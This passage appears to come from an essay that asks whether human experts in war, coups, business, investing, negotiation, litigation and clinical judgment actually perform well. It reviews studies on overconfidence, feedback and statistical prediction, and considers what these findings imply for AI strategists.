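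The argument most relevant to scoring is that people judge a strategy in hindsight, by its result, but the strategist had to choose before anyone knew the result. Churchill's refusal to negotiate with Hitler in 1940 now looks wise, but at the time Britain had no clear route to victory, and its survival depended in large part on later decisions by Germany, Japan and the United States. If Hitler had not invaded the Soviet Union, historians might describe the same decision as reckless. Betts replies that a strategy is a bet, and that people can ask whether a bet was reasonable given what the strategist knew, even if it lost. This standard is fair but hard to apply to a war, because each war happens only once.

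A related argument is that war is too complex for plans to have their intended effects, because small accidents can have large consequences and the enemy reacts. Betts accepts that plans often fail this way but denies that they always do. Some campaigns go roughly as their planners intended, and a side with a large enough advantage can absorb many surprises. If actions in war had no dependable effects, nobody could justify starting a war for any purpose.

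Other arguments concern the strategist's own mind. Leaders may act from motives they do not understand, and nobody can keep track of all the links between a bombing raid and a political settlement. Betts thinks claims about hidden motives are hard to prove and often explain little beyond the reasons leaders give. He takes the limits of human reasoning more seriously and sees them as a reason to prefer simple plans to intricate ones.

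Plans that rely on coercion can also fail because the enemy misunderstands the message. A government may bomb a few targets to signal that worse will follow, while the other side, with a different history and different assumptions, sees weakness or an insult. Betts answers that not every strategy depends on persuading the enemy. For example, an army that occupies a province controls it however the enemy interprets the move.

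The remaining arguments are about carrying out the plan. Orders arrive late and equipment breaks. Military organisations follow their own routines, which may not serve the political aim. The passions and costs of a war change what each side is fighting for. Democratic governments change course under pressure from voters, and politicians compromise between rival plans in ways that may achieve less than either plan would. Betts expects these difficulties to persist and treats them as reasons to leave slack in a plan, avoid half-measures and use force only when the stakes justify a large risk of failure.

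His conclusion is that the prospects for carrying out any particular strategy are "weak at best", although he describes several situations in which strategy can work. He later extended the inquiry to a state's overall plan for its place in the world in Betts (2021), in *Is Grand Strategy an Illusion?*

Betts's ten arguments apply to some strategists more than others. Hindsight and complexity would be as much of a problem for a machine as for a general. Muddled motives and a narrow span of attention are human weaknesses, which a machine might have to a lesser degree or in another form. Late orders and wavering politicians would hamper any planner who relies on other people to carry out the plan. The arguments therefore leave open whether a better strategist would get better results, but they suggest that much of the improvement in strategy would be lost in execution.

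### Coups and assassinations

A coup is a smaller contest than a war and usually has a clear result within days. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, found 457 attempts in 94 countries, and 227 of them (49.7%) succeeded. This success rate resembles the score of two evenly matched chess players, but it depends on what they chose to count.

Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the country's chief executive. It succeeds if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The men who detained President Gorbachev in August 1991 failed because they lasted only three days, while a coup whose junta fell on the tenth day would count as a success. Powell and Thyne concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The alternative, asking whether the plotters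 got the government they wanted, is hard to apply because outsiders seldom know what plotters want. The officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005, for example, then held elections and barred members of the military from running.

Powell and Thyne also leave out plots and rumours. The press often misses them, and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. This is sensible for a historical dataset, but it removes many of the conspirators' failures, since a colonel whom the police arrest while he is still planning has failed as surely as one who loses a gunfight at the palace. When they checked 14 earlier lists of coups, they found 167 entries in which nobody had openly tried to take power, most of them plots and rumours. If all of those counted as failed attempts, the success rate would drop from 50% to

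$$\frac{227}{457 + 167} \approx 36\%$$

The true figure could be higher or lower than this, because some of those plots were fictitious and many real ones never became public.

Success rates varied by region, from 33% of Europe's 12 attempts to 56% of Asia's 59. Twelve of the 18 attempts from 2003 onwards succeeded, which Powell and Thyne describe as a spike. But with only 18 attempts, at least 12 would succeed about one time in eight even if the underlying rate had stayed at 50%.

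Later counts have changed the picture very little. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* reports 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, and *Leadership Transitions and Survival* puts the number of successes up to 2024 at 245. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* also explains why the success rate is so high. Failure may mean prison, exile or death, sometimes for the plotters' families as well, so few people will try without some assurance of success. The number of attempts is only about 4% of the more than 12,000 country-years since 1950 (a country-year is one country observed for one year).

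By definition, the plotters also already hold a position inside the state, and many command soldiers. Even a senior position may not be enough. Mamadou Dia was prime minister of Senegal when he attempted a coup in 1962, and he failed because he could not win support throughout the military. We therefore can't use the 50% rate to estimate how even a clever outsider would do.

It also doesn't measure the defenders' skill. Bodyguards and security services lose about half of the open attempts, but their best work is deterring plotters from trying at all, which the dataset doesn't record.

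Assassins have a worse record. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, covers 298 publicly reported attempts on the lives of national leaders since 1875. The leader died in 59 of them, or about one in five. Among attempts in which a weapon went off, the share was about a quarter. These are poor odds for someone with one chance, though less so for an attacker who could try many times.

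Once an assassin's gun or bomb has gone off, luck often decides whether the leader dies. In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. Jones and Olken compared countries where an assassin killed the leader with countries where the attempt narrowly failed. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so the comparison shows what the leader's death changed. Jones and Olken found that a country was more likely to move towards democracy after the assassination of an autocrat than after a failed attempt.

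So an assassin can change a country's course, but the one-in-five figure measures only whether the leader died, not whether the killer got the political result he wanted. It also combines lone amateurs with organised conspiracies. A low success rate could reflect incompetent attackers, good bodyguards or bad luck, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

### How much difference a chief executive makes

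Business offers far more data than war, and firms publish their results every year. Researchers estimate how much of those results is due to the chief executive by a method called variance decomposition. They collect a measure of performance, such as profit as a share of assets, for many firms over many years, and split each result into parts:

$$\text{result} = \text{year} + \text{industry} + \text{firm} + \text{chief executive} + \text{remainder}$$

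The year part captures booms and recessions, the industry part captures how some industries are more profitable than others, and the firm part captures whatever stays the same at a company under all its leaders. The chief executive's part is how far the company's average result under one leader differs from what the other parts predict. The "CEO effect" is this part's share of the total variation in results.

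The management scholar Markus Fitza objected in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014) that much of the measured CEO effect could be chance. Executives serve for only a few years, so a company's average performance under any one of them always includes some luck, which the method counts as part of the executive's effect.

An invented example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that profits vary purely by chance, and that every firm has twenty years of results under four chief executives, who serve five years each. The average of five random results has one fifth the variance of a single result, so differences between executives' averages will account for about 20% of the total variance. Differences between the firms' twenty-year averages account for about 5%, which the method assigns to the firm. That leaves about 15% to appear as a CEO effect,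 although no executive affected profits.

An estimate of 15% in such a sample would therefore not be evidence of skill. Fitza argued that researchers must compare their estimates with what chance would produce, not with zero. He concluded that much of the effect in earlier studies might disappear under that comparison.

Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (2017), in which they used a multilevel model, a statistical method that allows for the noise in short averages. If $\sigma^2_{CEO}$ is the real variation between executives, $\sigma^2$ the year-to-year noise and $n$ the number of years each one serves, then

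$$\text{variation between executives' averages} = \sigma^2_{CEO} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The model in effect estimates the second term and removes it. If the noise has a variance of 100 and each executive serves five years, luck contributes 20 to the variance of the executives' averages. If that variance is 30, the model attributes the other 10 to the executives. In the dice example, it would attribute almost nothing to them. Quigley and Graffin concluded that the real effect of executives was substantial.

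Fitza disagreed in a reply the same year, subtitled *Reaffirming that the CEO Effect Is Mostly Due to Chance*. One reason for caution is that the simple form of the correction works only if luck is independent from one year to the next. A drug company may profit throughout a new CEO's five-year term from a patent obtained under her predecessor. This luck does not average out within her term, so a model that treats each year's luck as independent will attribute the profits to her.

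Quigley and Graffin have the stronger argument about method, since a model that allows for noise is better than one that ignores it. But neither side can observe how the same company would have done over the same five years under a different leader, so the size of the effect remains in doubt.

Even a precise figure would not settle whether CEOs have expertise, because variance decomposition measures how much executives differ from one another, not how much they achieve. Boards choose from a narrow group of experienced people, who compete against rivals from the same group. The heads of large Swedish companies, for instance, scored well above average on military intelligence tests. The CEO effect would be zero if all of these people were equally brilliant, and also if they were all equally useless. To find out which is the case, somebody would have to put ordinary people in charge of large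 companies, which shareholders have not allowed.

### Fund managers against the index

Professional investors have the clearest record of any strategists. Their results are public, frequent and measured in money, and anyone can compare them with an index, which is the average return on a list of shares. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes such indices, 65% of the American funds that pick shares in large companies did worse in 2024 than the S&P 500, the main index of those companies. Over the fifteen years to the end of 2024, about nine in ten did worse than the index.

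An investor who bought and held the whole index would have beaten most of these professionals. Tetlock's experts similarly lost to a rule that predicted no change. But unlike that rule, index investing relies heavily on the work of the experts it beats. When a fund manager finds that a company's shares are underpriced, she buys them and pushes the price up. By the time an index fund buys them, the price already reflects what she and her rivals know, so a passive investor benefits from their research without paying for it.

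The economist William Sharpe showed in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991) that the average professional investor must trail the market after costs, however talented the managers are. Suppose the market returns 8% in a year. Index funds hold the market, so they earn 8% before costs. Everyone else together holds what is left, which is also the market in the same proportions, so they too earn 8% on average before costs. If they charge 1%, their clients get 7% on average.

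The record shows that few managers are far enough ahead of the others to cover their fees for long, but not that they understand companies badly. Unlike a chess novice, a novice who picks shares at random will do about as well as the professionals before costs, because market prices protect him from most of his ignorance. This protection is specific to markets, since a novice general has no way to adopt the average of all other generals' plans.

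### Telling poor judgment from strong opponents

Of these records, the fund managers' is the clearest case of poor results caused by strong opponents. The wars since 1945 are the best evidence of poor judgment, because the attackers could have stayed at peace and because officials show the same overconfidence when nobody is fighting them. That evidence is not conclusive, because some wars ended in draws and some governments may have knowingly started wars they were unlikely to win. The records of coups, assassinations and companies don't show whether strong opponents or poor judgment was responsible. To find out, researchers would need either the estimates the strategists made beforehand or a way to put a different person in the same position.

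Contests therefore support the objection from human failure less than forecasts do. Tetlock's experts did badly against a fixed standard, which any machine could also be tested against. A general who loses half his battles is measured against other generals instead, so a machine would have to beat those generals half the time to match him.

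## Scoring negotiators

Researchers can score negotiators against a fixed standard, which they can't do for most wars or business plans. In a typical laboratory exercise, each side gets a private sheet showing how many points every possible term is worth to it. The researchers write both sheets, so they can work out the best deal available and count the points the two sides failed to claim.

Suppose a buyer and a seller of machinery have to agree on a delivery date and a payment date. The buyer scores 400 points for getting its preferred delivery date, and the seller scores 100 for getting its own. For the payment date, the values are reversed.

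| Agreement | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet halfway on both dates | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Buyer gets its way on delivery, seller on payment | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Buyer gets its way on delivery, and they meet halfway on payment | 450 | 200 | 650 |
| Buyer gets its way on both | 500 | 0 | 500 |

Meeting halfway looks fair but leaves 300 of the 800 available points unclaimed. If $x$ is how far the buyer gets its way on delivery, from 0 to 1, and $y$ is how far it does on payment, the total is

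$$(400x + 100y) + \big(100(1-x) + 400(1-y)\big) = 500 + 300(x - y)$$

This is largest when $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0. Two people who compromise equally on everything have $x = y$, so they never get more than 500.

The total measures how well the pair did together. A buyer who cares only about its own score would prefer the third agreement to the second, because it gets 450 points instead of 400, although the seller loses 200. Dividing the points is a contest, so a negotiator's own share depends on the opponent, just as a general's win rate does. Unclaimed points, by contrast, show that both sides could have had more.

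The order of discussion can make people miss such trades. In *Negotiation in small groups*, Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) had groups of three negotiate over three issues. Groups that settled one issue at a time were less likely to find mutually beneficial agreements than groups that discussed all three as a package. A buyer who has already compromised on delivery, for example, can no longer offer that concession in exchange for better payment terms.

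### Assuming that the other side wants the opposite

In two studies, Thompson and Hastie (1990, *Social perception in negotiation*) found that most negotiators begin by assuming that whatever is good for them is equally bad for the other side. If that were true of the machinery sale, delivery would be worth 400 to the seller as well, and payment would be worth 100. Every agreement would then total 500 and meeting halfway would waste nothing, so compromising is sensible for negotiators who hold this false belief.

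Many people corrected the belief as they talked, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who corrected it early earned more than those who corrected it late. A companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990), found the same assumption in negotiators' numerical estimates and in what they said when asked to think aloud. It concluded that starting with the wrong belief need not harm a negotiator who discovers the mistake in time.

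Sometimes the two sides want the same thing and still fail to get it. If the buyer and the seller both want delivery in March, but each assumes that the other wants May, they may settle on April, which suits neither. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found such agreements to be pervasive. Some people accepted a worse outcome even after realising that their interests matched.

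These failures are stronger evidence of poor judgment than a lost war, because a better deal was available and no opponent had any reason to prevent it. Both negotiators share the failure, since either could have raised both scores by asking the right question, if the other was willing to answer.

Suspicion makes that harder. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes research in which people valued a concession less when an opponent made it than when their own side did. If the seller readily offers the buyer's preferred delivery date, the buyer may conclude that the date isn't worth much. The seller did give up little, but the buyer still gains 400 points.

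### Whether expertise helps

Many of these experiments used novices, whose mistakes may be weak evidence about professionals. Neale and Northcraft (1986), in *Experts, amateurs, and refrigerators*, compared expert and amateur negotiators on a task that was new to them, and the experts did better. This counts against the objection from human failure. Because the task was new, the experts' advantage can't have come only from knowing their own market, so they must have had some general skill.

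Practice seems to teach negotiators to trade one issue against another, but not to recognise an issue on which both sides want the same thing. In *The influence of experience on negotiation performance*, Thompson found that people who had learned the first skill could use it again in different negotiations, but were much less able to learn the second. This fits Thompson and Hastie's finding that the mistakes people make in these two skills are unrelated, so a person can stop making one and continue to make the other.

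There is little evidence on whether paid negotiation training helps. Movius (2008) writes in *The Effectiveness of Negotiation Training* that organisations may have spent billions of dollars on it over a decade, but that few researchers had studied its effects systematically.

### Settlement offers that lawyers turned down

Outside the laboratory, nobody can see both sides' scoring sheets. Lawsuits come closest to laboratory conditions, because the parties exchange offers in dollars and a court may later value the claim itself. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) examined 2,054 civil cases in California in which settlement talks failed and a judge, jury or arbitrator then decided. The handouts for the Contra Costa County Bar Association's *A Mediation Skills Workshop* reprint the study in full.

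Their test was whether a party would have done at least as well by accepting the other side's last offer. Suppose the plaintiff demands $300,000 and the defendant offers $100,000. If the court awards $60,000, the plaintiff made an error that cost $40,000. If it awards $400,000, the defendant made an error that cost $100,000. An award between the offer and the demand counts as no error by either side.

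| | Plaintiffs | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which this side erred | 61.2% | 24.3% |
| Average cost of an error | $43,100 | $1,140,000 |
| Average cost spread over all cases | $26,400 | $277,300 |

Plaintiffs erred more often, but defendants' errors cost far more. Both sides had been right to refuse in only 14.5% of cases. Three earlier samples, collected by other researchers from the same Californian publication, gave very similar error rates.

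However, "error" here means only a decision that turned out badly, and a long shot can be worth taking in court, as in war. A plaintiff with a 20% chance of winning $1 million is right to refuse a $50,000 settlement if she can bear the risk and the legal fees, yet by this test her refusal will count as an error four times out of five.

Weighting the study's three groups of cases by size gives a mean award of about $536,000, compared with a mean last offer of about $112,000 and a mean last demand of about $667,000. Before legal costs, plaintiffs as a group won nearly five times what defendants had offered, and defendants paid less on average than plaintiffs had demanded. A few enormous awards dominate these averages, so the averages don't prove that the typical plaintiff chose well, but they do rule out reading the 61% as the share of foolish decisions.

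The cost of the trial itself is the clearer waste. An award moves money from one party to the other, whereas legal fees are lost to both, like the unclaimed points in the machinery sale. If the two sides had settled before trial for the sum the court later awarded, each would have saved its trial costs. Kiser and colleagues left those costs out of their measure, so the table does not show this shared loss.

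The circumstances of the case predicted errors better than lawyers' personal characteristics did. The type of claim, the kind of tribunal and the use of formal offers that carry a financial penalty for refusal all helped predict errors. Years of experience, firm size and law school rank were dropped in the same statistical selection. Plaintiffs erred in 64% of jury trials and 29% of arbitrations, while defendants erred in 22% of jury trials and 45% of arbitrations.

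Lawyers who also worked as mediators seemed to do better. Neither side erred in 21% of the 369 cases where such a lawyer represented a party, compared with 14.5% of cases in the main sample. These lawyers may have understood settlement better or taken on different clients, and their cases came from a much longer period, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Cases that never reach a verdict

Most lawsuits settle, and a settled case has no verdict to compare with the offers. The cases that do go to trial are a poor sample of lawyers' judgment, because disputes tend to get that far when somebody has misjudged them.

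The effect can be strong. Suppose every case is really worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $20,000. Each side independently estimates the award at $70,000, $100,000 or $130,000, with equal probability. The plaintiff will accept as little as her estimate minus $20,000, and the defendant will pay up to his estimate plus $20,000, so they can settle unless her estimate is more than $40,000 above his. That happens only when she estimates $130,000 and he estimates $70,000, which is one case in nine.

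In this example, each side's estimates are right on average. Yet in every case that goes to trial, each side is too optimistic by $30,000. A researcher who looked only at verdicts would miss the eight out of nine cases that settled, and would conclude that all lawyers are overconfident.

The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein built a theory on this kind of selection. If both sides predict equally well and have the same amount at stake, the cases that reach trial should mainly be close ones, and plaintiffs should win about half of them whatever the subject. Kiser and colleagues instead found that plaintiffs won money in 63% of contract cases but only 20% of medical malpractice cases. Unequal stakes could explain part of the difference. A doctor whose reputation is at risk may pay generously to settle the cases she would probably lose and fight the rest. Selection clearly affects which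 cases reach trial, but the theory is too simple a description of it to be used to correct the error rates.

### Lawyers' predictions about their own cases

A better method is to ask lawyers for their estimates in advance and include the cases that later settle. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, did this with 481 American lawyers who each had a case due for trial within six to twelve months. The lawyers stated the minimum result they would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving at least that. About three fifths of the cases then settled, and 31% went to trial.

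On average, the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of meeting their goal, and 57% met it. The errors were larger at both ends of the confidence range. Lawyers who put their chances at 45% or below, averaging 27%, succeeded 48% of the time. Those who put their chances at 86% or more succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. More confident lawyers did succeed more often, but the lawyers' probabilities were much too extreme.

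Experience made no measurable difference to how well lawyers predicted their results. Lawyers with more than ten years of practice gave themselves a 63% chance of success and succeeded 55% of the time, while those with ten years or less gave themselves 65% and succeeded 57% of the time. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that senior lawyers may handle harder cases, which would hide any improvement in their judgment.

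They also asked some lawyers to list reasons why they might fail before giving a probability. Average confidence was 64.3% with or without the list, and 18 lawyers in that group declined to think of any reasons. Friedman's two-minute explanation of other people's overconfidence had worked better on military officers. Listing reasons draws attention to the particular case, and lawyers may have an answer to each reason, but it is harder for them to dispute a figure for how often their peers are wrong.

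The study also has a selection problem. Of the 859 lawyers who answered the first survey, 378 dropped out of the analysis, mostly because the court had postponed their trials beyond the end of the research, and postponed cases may be more complicated than the others. The lawyers also set their own goals, so a 57% success rate depends on how ambitious they were as well as how well they understood the case.

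Lawyers may also choose to represent a plaintiff because they already believe in the claim, so their belief may not result from the role. Spamann (2024) raises this problem and describes experiments that avoid it by assigning students to a side at random. The students still tended to overestimate the strength of their own case, which led to failed negotiations. Taking a side can therefore distort judgment by itself, at least in students.

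*Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) found that lawyers judged an outcome more likely when it was described in more detail. This is another weakness they share with Tetlock's foxes, who overestimated the likelihood of detailed scenarios for the break-up of Canada.

### Reading the other side

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, examined the general ability to tell when someone is lying, which experienced negotiators are often assumed to have. It combined the results of 206 documents and more than 24,000 judges. Without special aids or training, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would give about 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they leaned towards believing what they heard.

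Police officers have more practice at detecting lies, but the evidence on their accuracy is mixed. Saul Kassin, Christian Meissner and Rebecca Norwick (2005) showed investigators and students ten confessions by prisoners, half of them false. The students were more accurate overall, but the investigators were more confident. Officers did better in a study by Samantha Mann, Aldert Vrij and Ray Bull (2004), which showed 99 British officers clips from interviews with real suspects. They were right about 65% of the time, perhaps because the suspects had far more to lose than volunteers in a laboratory.

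Even 65% accuracy is a weak basis for a business deal. Suppose a seller of machinery lies in one statement out of five, and a buyer detects 65% of lies and recognises 65% of truths. In a hundred statements, she will suspect 13 lies and 28 truths, so about two thirds of her suspicions will be mistaken. She would do better to have an engineer inspect the machinery, and an AI negotiator that couldn't see the seller's face would lose little.

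Negotiators also misread honest behaviour. A buyer with a cheaper offer from another supplier will usually push hard, whatever her temperament, because she can buy elsewhere. *Misperceiving negotiation counterparts* reports that people mainly attribute such behaviour to personality and conclude that the other person is disagreeable. They usually don't know enough about the other side's alternatives to see the real reason. Treating the buyer as hostile may then make her hostile, which would seem to confirm the mistaken judgement.

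Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2000), in *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining*, studied a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Players rejected more offers from proposers they knew had lied than from truthful ones, but the exposed liars hardly changed their behaviour afterwards.

### What a laboratory exercise leaves out

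Most bargaining experiments bring strangers together for one meeting. They leave out preparing for the meeting and carrying out the agreement, although practising negotiators spend much of their effort on both. A supplier who has sold to the same factory for twenty years already knows that the manager cares more about delivery than payment. The supplier may need only a minute to find a trade that two students miss, so laboratory scores could make professionals look worse than they are in their usual dealings.

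Reputation changes what counts as a good result. The buyer who took 450 points and left the seller with 200 scored well, but the seller may refuse the next contract or warn other firms. A long relationship can also lead people to accept a poor deal rather than offend a partner, and a single exercise would not show which effect is larger.

The ability to walk away matters at least as much as negotiating skill. Mannix and colleagues found that individual profit rose with the value of what a participant would receive if the talks failed. The experimenter fixes that value in an exercise, but a real company can improve it beforehand, for example by finding a second supplier, and the talks may then require little skill.

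People are poor at walking away from deals they should refuse. *Avoiding the Agreement Trap* describes a property negotiation designed so that both sides would do best by not making a deal, yet people negotiating alone were too ready to agree. Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson (2010), in *The agreement bias in negotiation*, found that adding just one teammate made refusal more likely. They suggest that a second person helps to process the information and that people negotiating alone are more anxious to be liked. Governments and large companies normally negotiate in teams, so studies of individuals probably exaggerate this failing.

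Participants in an exercise can also agree to a deal without anyone else's approval. A union leader needs her members' votes and a diplomat may need a parliament's approval, so each has to bargain with her own side as well. These limits can help a negotiator, because she has a reason not to concede if she can truthfully say that her members will reject anything less. They can also prevent a deal that both negotiators would have signed. In either case the result depends on the negotiator's position and the people she represents, which scores from an exercise between two strangers can't measure.

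## Checking whether missing feedback explains the failures

Years of practice made no measurable difference to how well Tetlock's experts or the American trial lawyers predicted outcomes. This may be because they seldom find out quickly and reliably whether they were right. Developers face the same problem when they try to train AI on politics or strategy. If missing feedback holds the experts back, people share the difficulty behind the proposed bound on AI.

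### When experience turns into skill

The psychologist Gary Klein studied expertise in firefighters, whose quick decisions were remarkably good, while his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors, including his own. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s, he felt certain that he could tell who would do well, but the training school's results showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing.

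Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they began writing *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but both concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must have stable links between what the expert can notice now and what happens later, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions are met.

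Firefighting meets both requirements fairly well. Klein and his colleagues found that fire commanders rarely compared options. They usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they saw a flaw. This works because burning buildings behave in regular ways, and because a commander with ten years' service has seen many fires and quickly sees the effects of his orders.

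Weather forecasting is similar. *Is teaching a wicked game*, a post on the education blog Learning Spy, quotes the psychologist Robin Hogarth's description of a meteorologist who gets "accurate and timely feedback" on her forecasts. If she forecasts each day whether it will rain, she gets more than 3,600 results in ten years. An analyst who forecasts whether a regime will survive the next ten years gets one result in that time, and may no longer be in the same job when it comes.

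Skill can also be uneven within one profession, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise" and regard as normal. Weather forecasters do better with temperature and rain than with hail. Intelligence analysts may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, but feedback on long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. This may partly explain why the Canadian analysts, who forecast some events only months ahead, scored so much better than Tetlock's experts, though they probably also had easier questions.

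Kahneman and Klein infer that long-range political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex, citing Tetlock's finding that experts did no better than newspaper readers. If they are right, better feedback would not help, since there would be nothing to learn. But the experts' failure is weak evidence for this, because people who never discover their mistakes would fail even where regularities exist, and Tetlock's statistical models did find some. Kahneman and Klein also place war alongside poker, as a field where much is uncertain but better moves reliably improve the odds. Generals have far fewer chances to learn from feedback, since they may fight only one or two wars while a poker player can play thousands of hands.

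### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can also do harm. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue and predicted typhoid. His unwashed hands were spreading the disease, so his predictions always came true and each new case seemed to confirm his method.

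Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if the situations people learn from match those in which they later apply what they learned, apart from random error. It is "wicked" if the two differ systematically. A larger sample reduces random error but may not reduce a systematic mismatch.

Suppose a party chooses only fluent speakers as candidates, and 60% of them win. The party concludes that fluency wins seats. The applicants it rejected might also have won 60% of the time, but they never stood, so the party cannot find out. Another ten elections would only make it more confident. In foreign policy, forecasters' own actions can make their forecasts look correct, as the typhoid doctor's did. A government that expects an attack may move troops to the border, and its neighbour may respond by doing the same, which seems to confirm the original fear.

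Opponents make an environment more wicked by changing it. Hogarth and colleagues accept that a changing environment can still be kind if people can learn the pattern of change, as they learn the seasons. People can learn to predict a rival who always copies the last winning message, but not one who deliberately varies their response.

### The shared-cause argument

These findings add a mechanism to the objection from human failure. Reinforcement learning and human intuition both depend on quick, reliable feedback, which reinforcement learning receives as a reward. Politics, strategy and much of negotiation provide little such feedback, so its absence should hold back both AI and human experts.

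A calculation shows how severe the shortage is for one person. Suppose one way of running a campaign wins 60% of the time and another wins 50%. A strategist runs twenty campaigns in her career, ten each way. If $n$ is the number of campaigns run each way, the typical chance error in the difference between the two win rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

With ten campaigns using each method, the error is 22 percentage points, more than twice the real difference, and the worse method will end up with the better record about one time in four. With 400 campaigns using each method, the error falls to 3.5 points and the worse method comes out ahead only about once in 500 comparisons, but no strategist could run 800 campaigns in a lifetime.

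However, missing feedback can't be the whole explanation, because some people fail to learn even when they get feedback. Kahneman remained confident in his assessments despite the training school's statistics. He and Klein also cite baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn which players succeed but still gave too much weight to a player's appearance.

### Fund managers who buy well and sell badly

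A better test would compare two tasks that the same people perform, one with good feedback and one without. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) comes close to this. It examines 783 share portfolios, averaging about $573 million, which professional managers ran mostly for institutions such as pension funds. The data cover 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales between 2000 and 2016.

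They compared each trade with a random choice from the same portfolio. For a purchase, they asked whether the stock did better than the manager's other holdings. For a sale, they asked whether those other holdings did better than the stock the manager sold:

$$\text{value of buying} = R_{buy} - R_{hold} \qquad \text{value of selling} = R_{hold} - R_{sell}$$

Here $R$ is the return over the following year, adjusted for risk. A manager with no skill would score about zero on both.

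| Percentage points after one year (standard error in brackets) | Purchases | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| All trades, compared with a random choice | +1.16 (0.24) | −0.80 (0.20) |
| Extra value on days when the company reported earnings | −0.32 (1.02) | +1.54 (0.80) |

The managers were good at buying but worse than chance at selling. For every million dollars of stock they sold, they would have been about $8,000 better off after a year if they had randomly picked which stocks to sell.

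Feedback on buying and selling differs, as it must if the shared-cause argument is right. A manager sees how the stocks she buys perform because they stay in her portfolio and affect its results, but she learns that a stock she sold went on rising only if she keeps watching it. One manager said in an interview that after selling a stock he deleted its name from his entire research universe. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues argue that standard client reports also expose poor purchases much better than poor sales.

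Their main explanation, though, is that managers focus their attention on finding the next stock to buy and often treat selling as a way to raise cash. Managers were over 50% more likely to sell their best and worst recent performers than stocks with middling returns, which suggests that they chose from the stocks they noticed most. Their sales did much better on days when the company reported its earnings, when they had reason to look closely at its stock. The improvement was 2.05 points over nine months, with a standard error of 0.77, but the one-year estimate is imprecise.

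So the managers probably could sell well when they paid attention (unless selling was easier on those days because there was fresh news to act on). Missing feedback then explains why their bad habit lasted more than why it began. This is a weaker claim than that people cannot acquire a skill without feedback, but it still supports a shared cause for human and AI failures, since neither a person nor a machine will correct an error that produces no signal.

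The purchases also raise doubt about Kahneman and Klein's view that the future price of a single stock is, to a good approximation, unpredictable. These managers were a select group who beat their benchmarks by about 2.6% a year, while most funds trail the index. A few people can learn to do well in a field even when the average record is poor.

Anyone can look up the price of a stock after selling it, so in markets the missing feedback exists and a simple program could supply it. In politics, there is no record of what a rejected policy would have achieved.

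### Simple formulas against trained judgment

If people learn little from noisy outcomes, a method that handles noise better should predict more accurately than they do. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared human predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The predicted outcomes included violence and success at college. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet were more accurate in almost every case.

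A much larger review by Grove and colleagues in 2000, which Kahneman and Klein also describe, covered 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference, so the formula matched or beat the clinicians in 94% of the studies. It did much better at detecting malingering, where the patient is trying to deceive the examiner.

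Inconsistency explains much of the gap, because people often judge the same case differently on different days. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from personality test profiles. He built a formula to imitate each clinician's judgments, and almost every formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

A little algebra makes this less surprising. Suppose a clinician's judgment is $J = L + e$, where $L$ is a consistent weighing of the test scores and $e$ is random variation unrelated to the patient. If $Y$ is the true condition, then

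$$\text{corr}(J,Y) = \text{corr}(L,Y) \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(L)}{\text{Var}(L) + \text{Var}(e)}}$$

If the random part varies as much as the consistent part, the square root is about 0.71. A clinician whose consistent rule has a correlation of 0.40 with the truth will then make judgments with a correlation of only 0.28. Using the formula instead gives 0.40, because it includes $L$ but not $e$.

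Goldberg's formulas were fitted to the clinicians' judgments, not to the patients' true conditions. An AI can therefore surpass the experts it imitates without any feedback on outcomes. This advantage is limited because imitation removes an expert's random errors but keeps the systematic ones, so a formula that copied the typhoid doctor would also copy his mistake of feeling patients' tongues.

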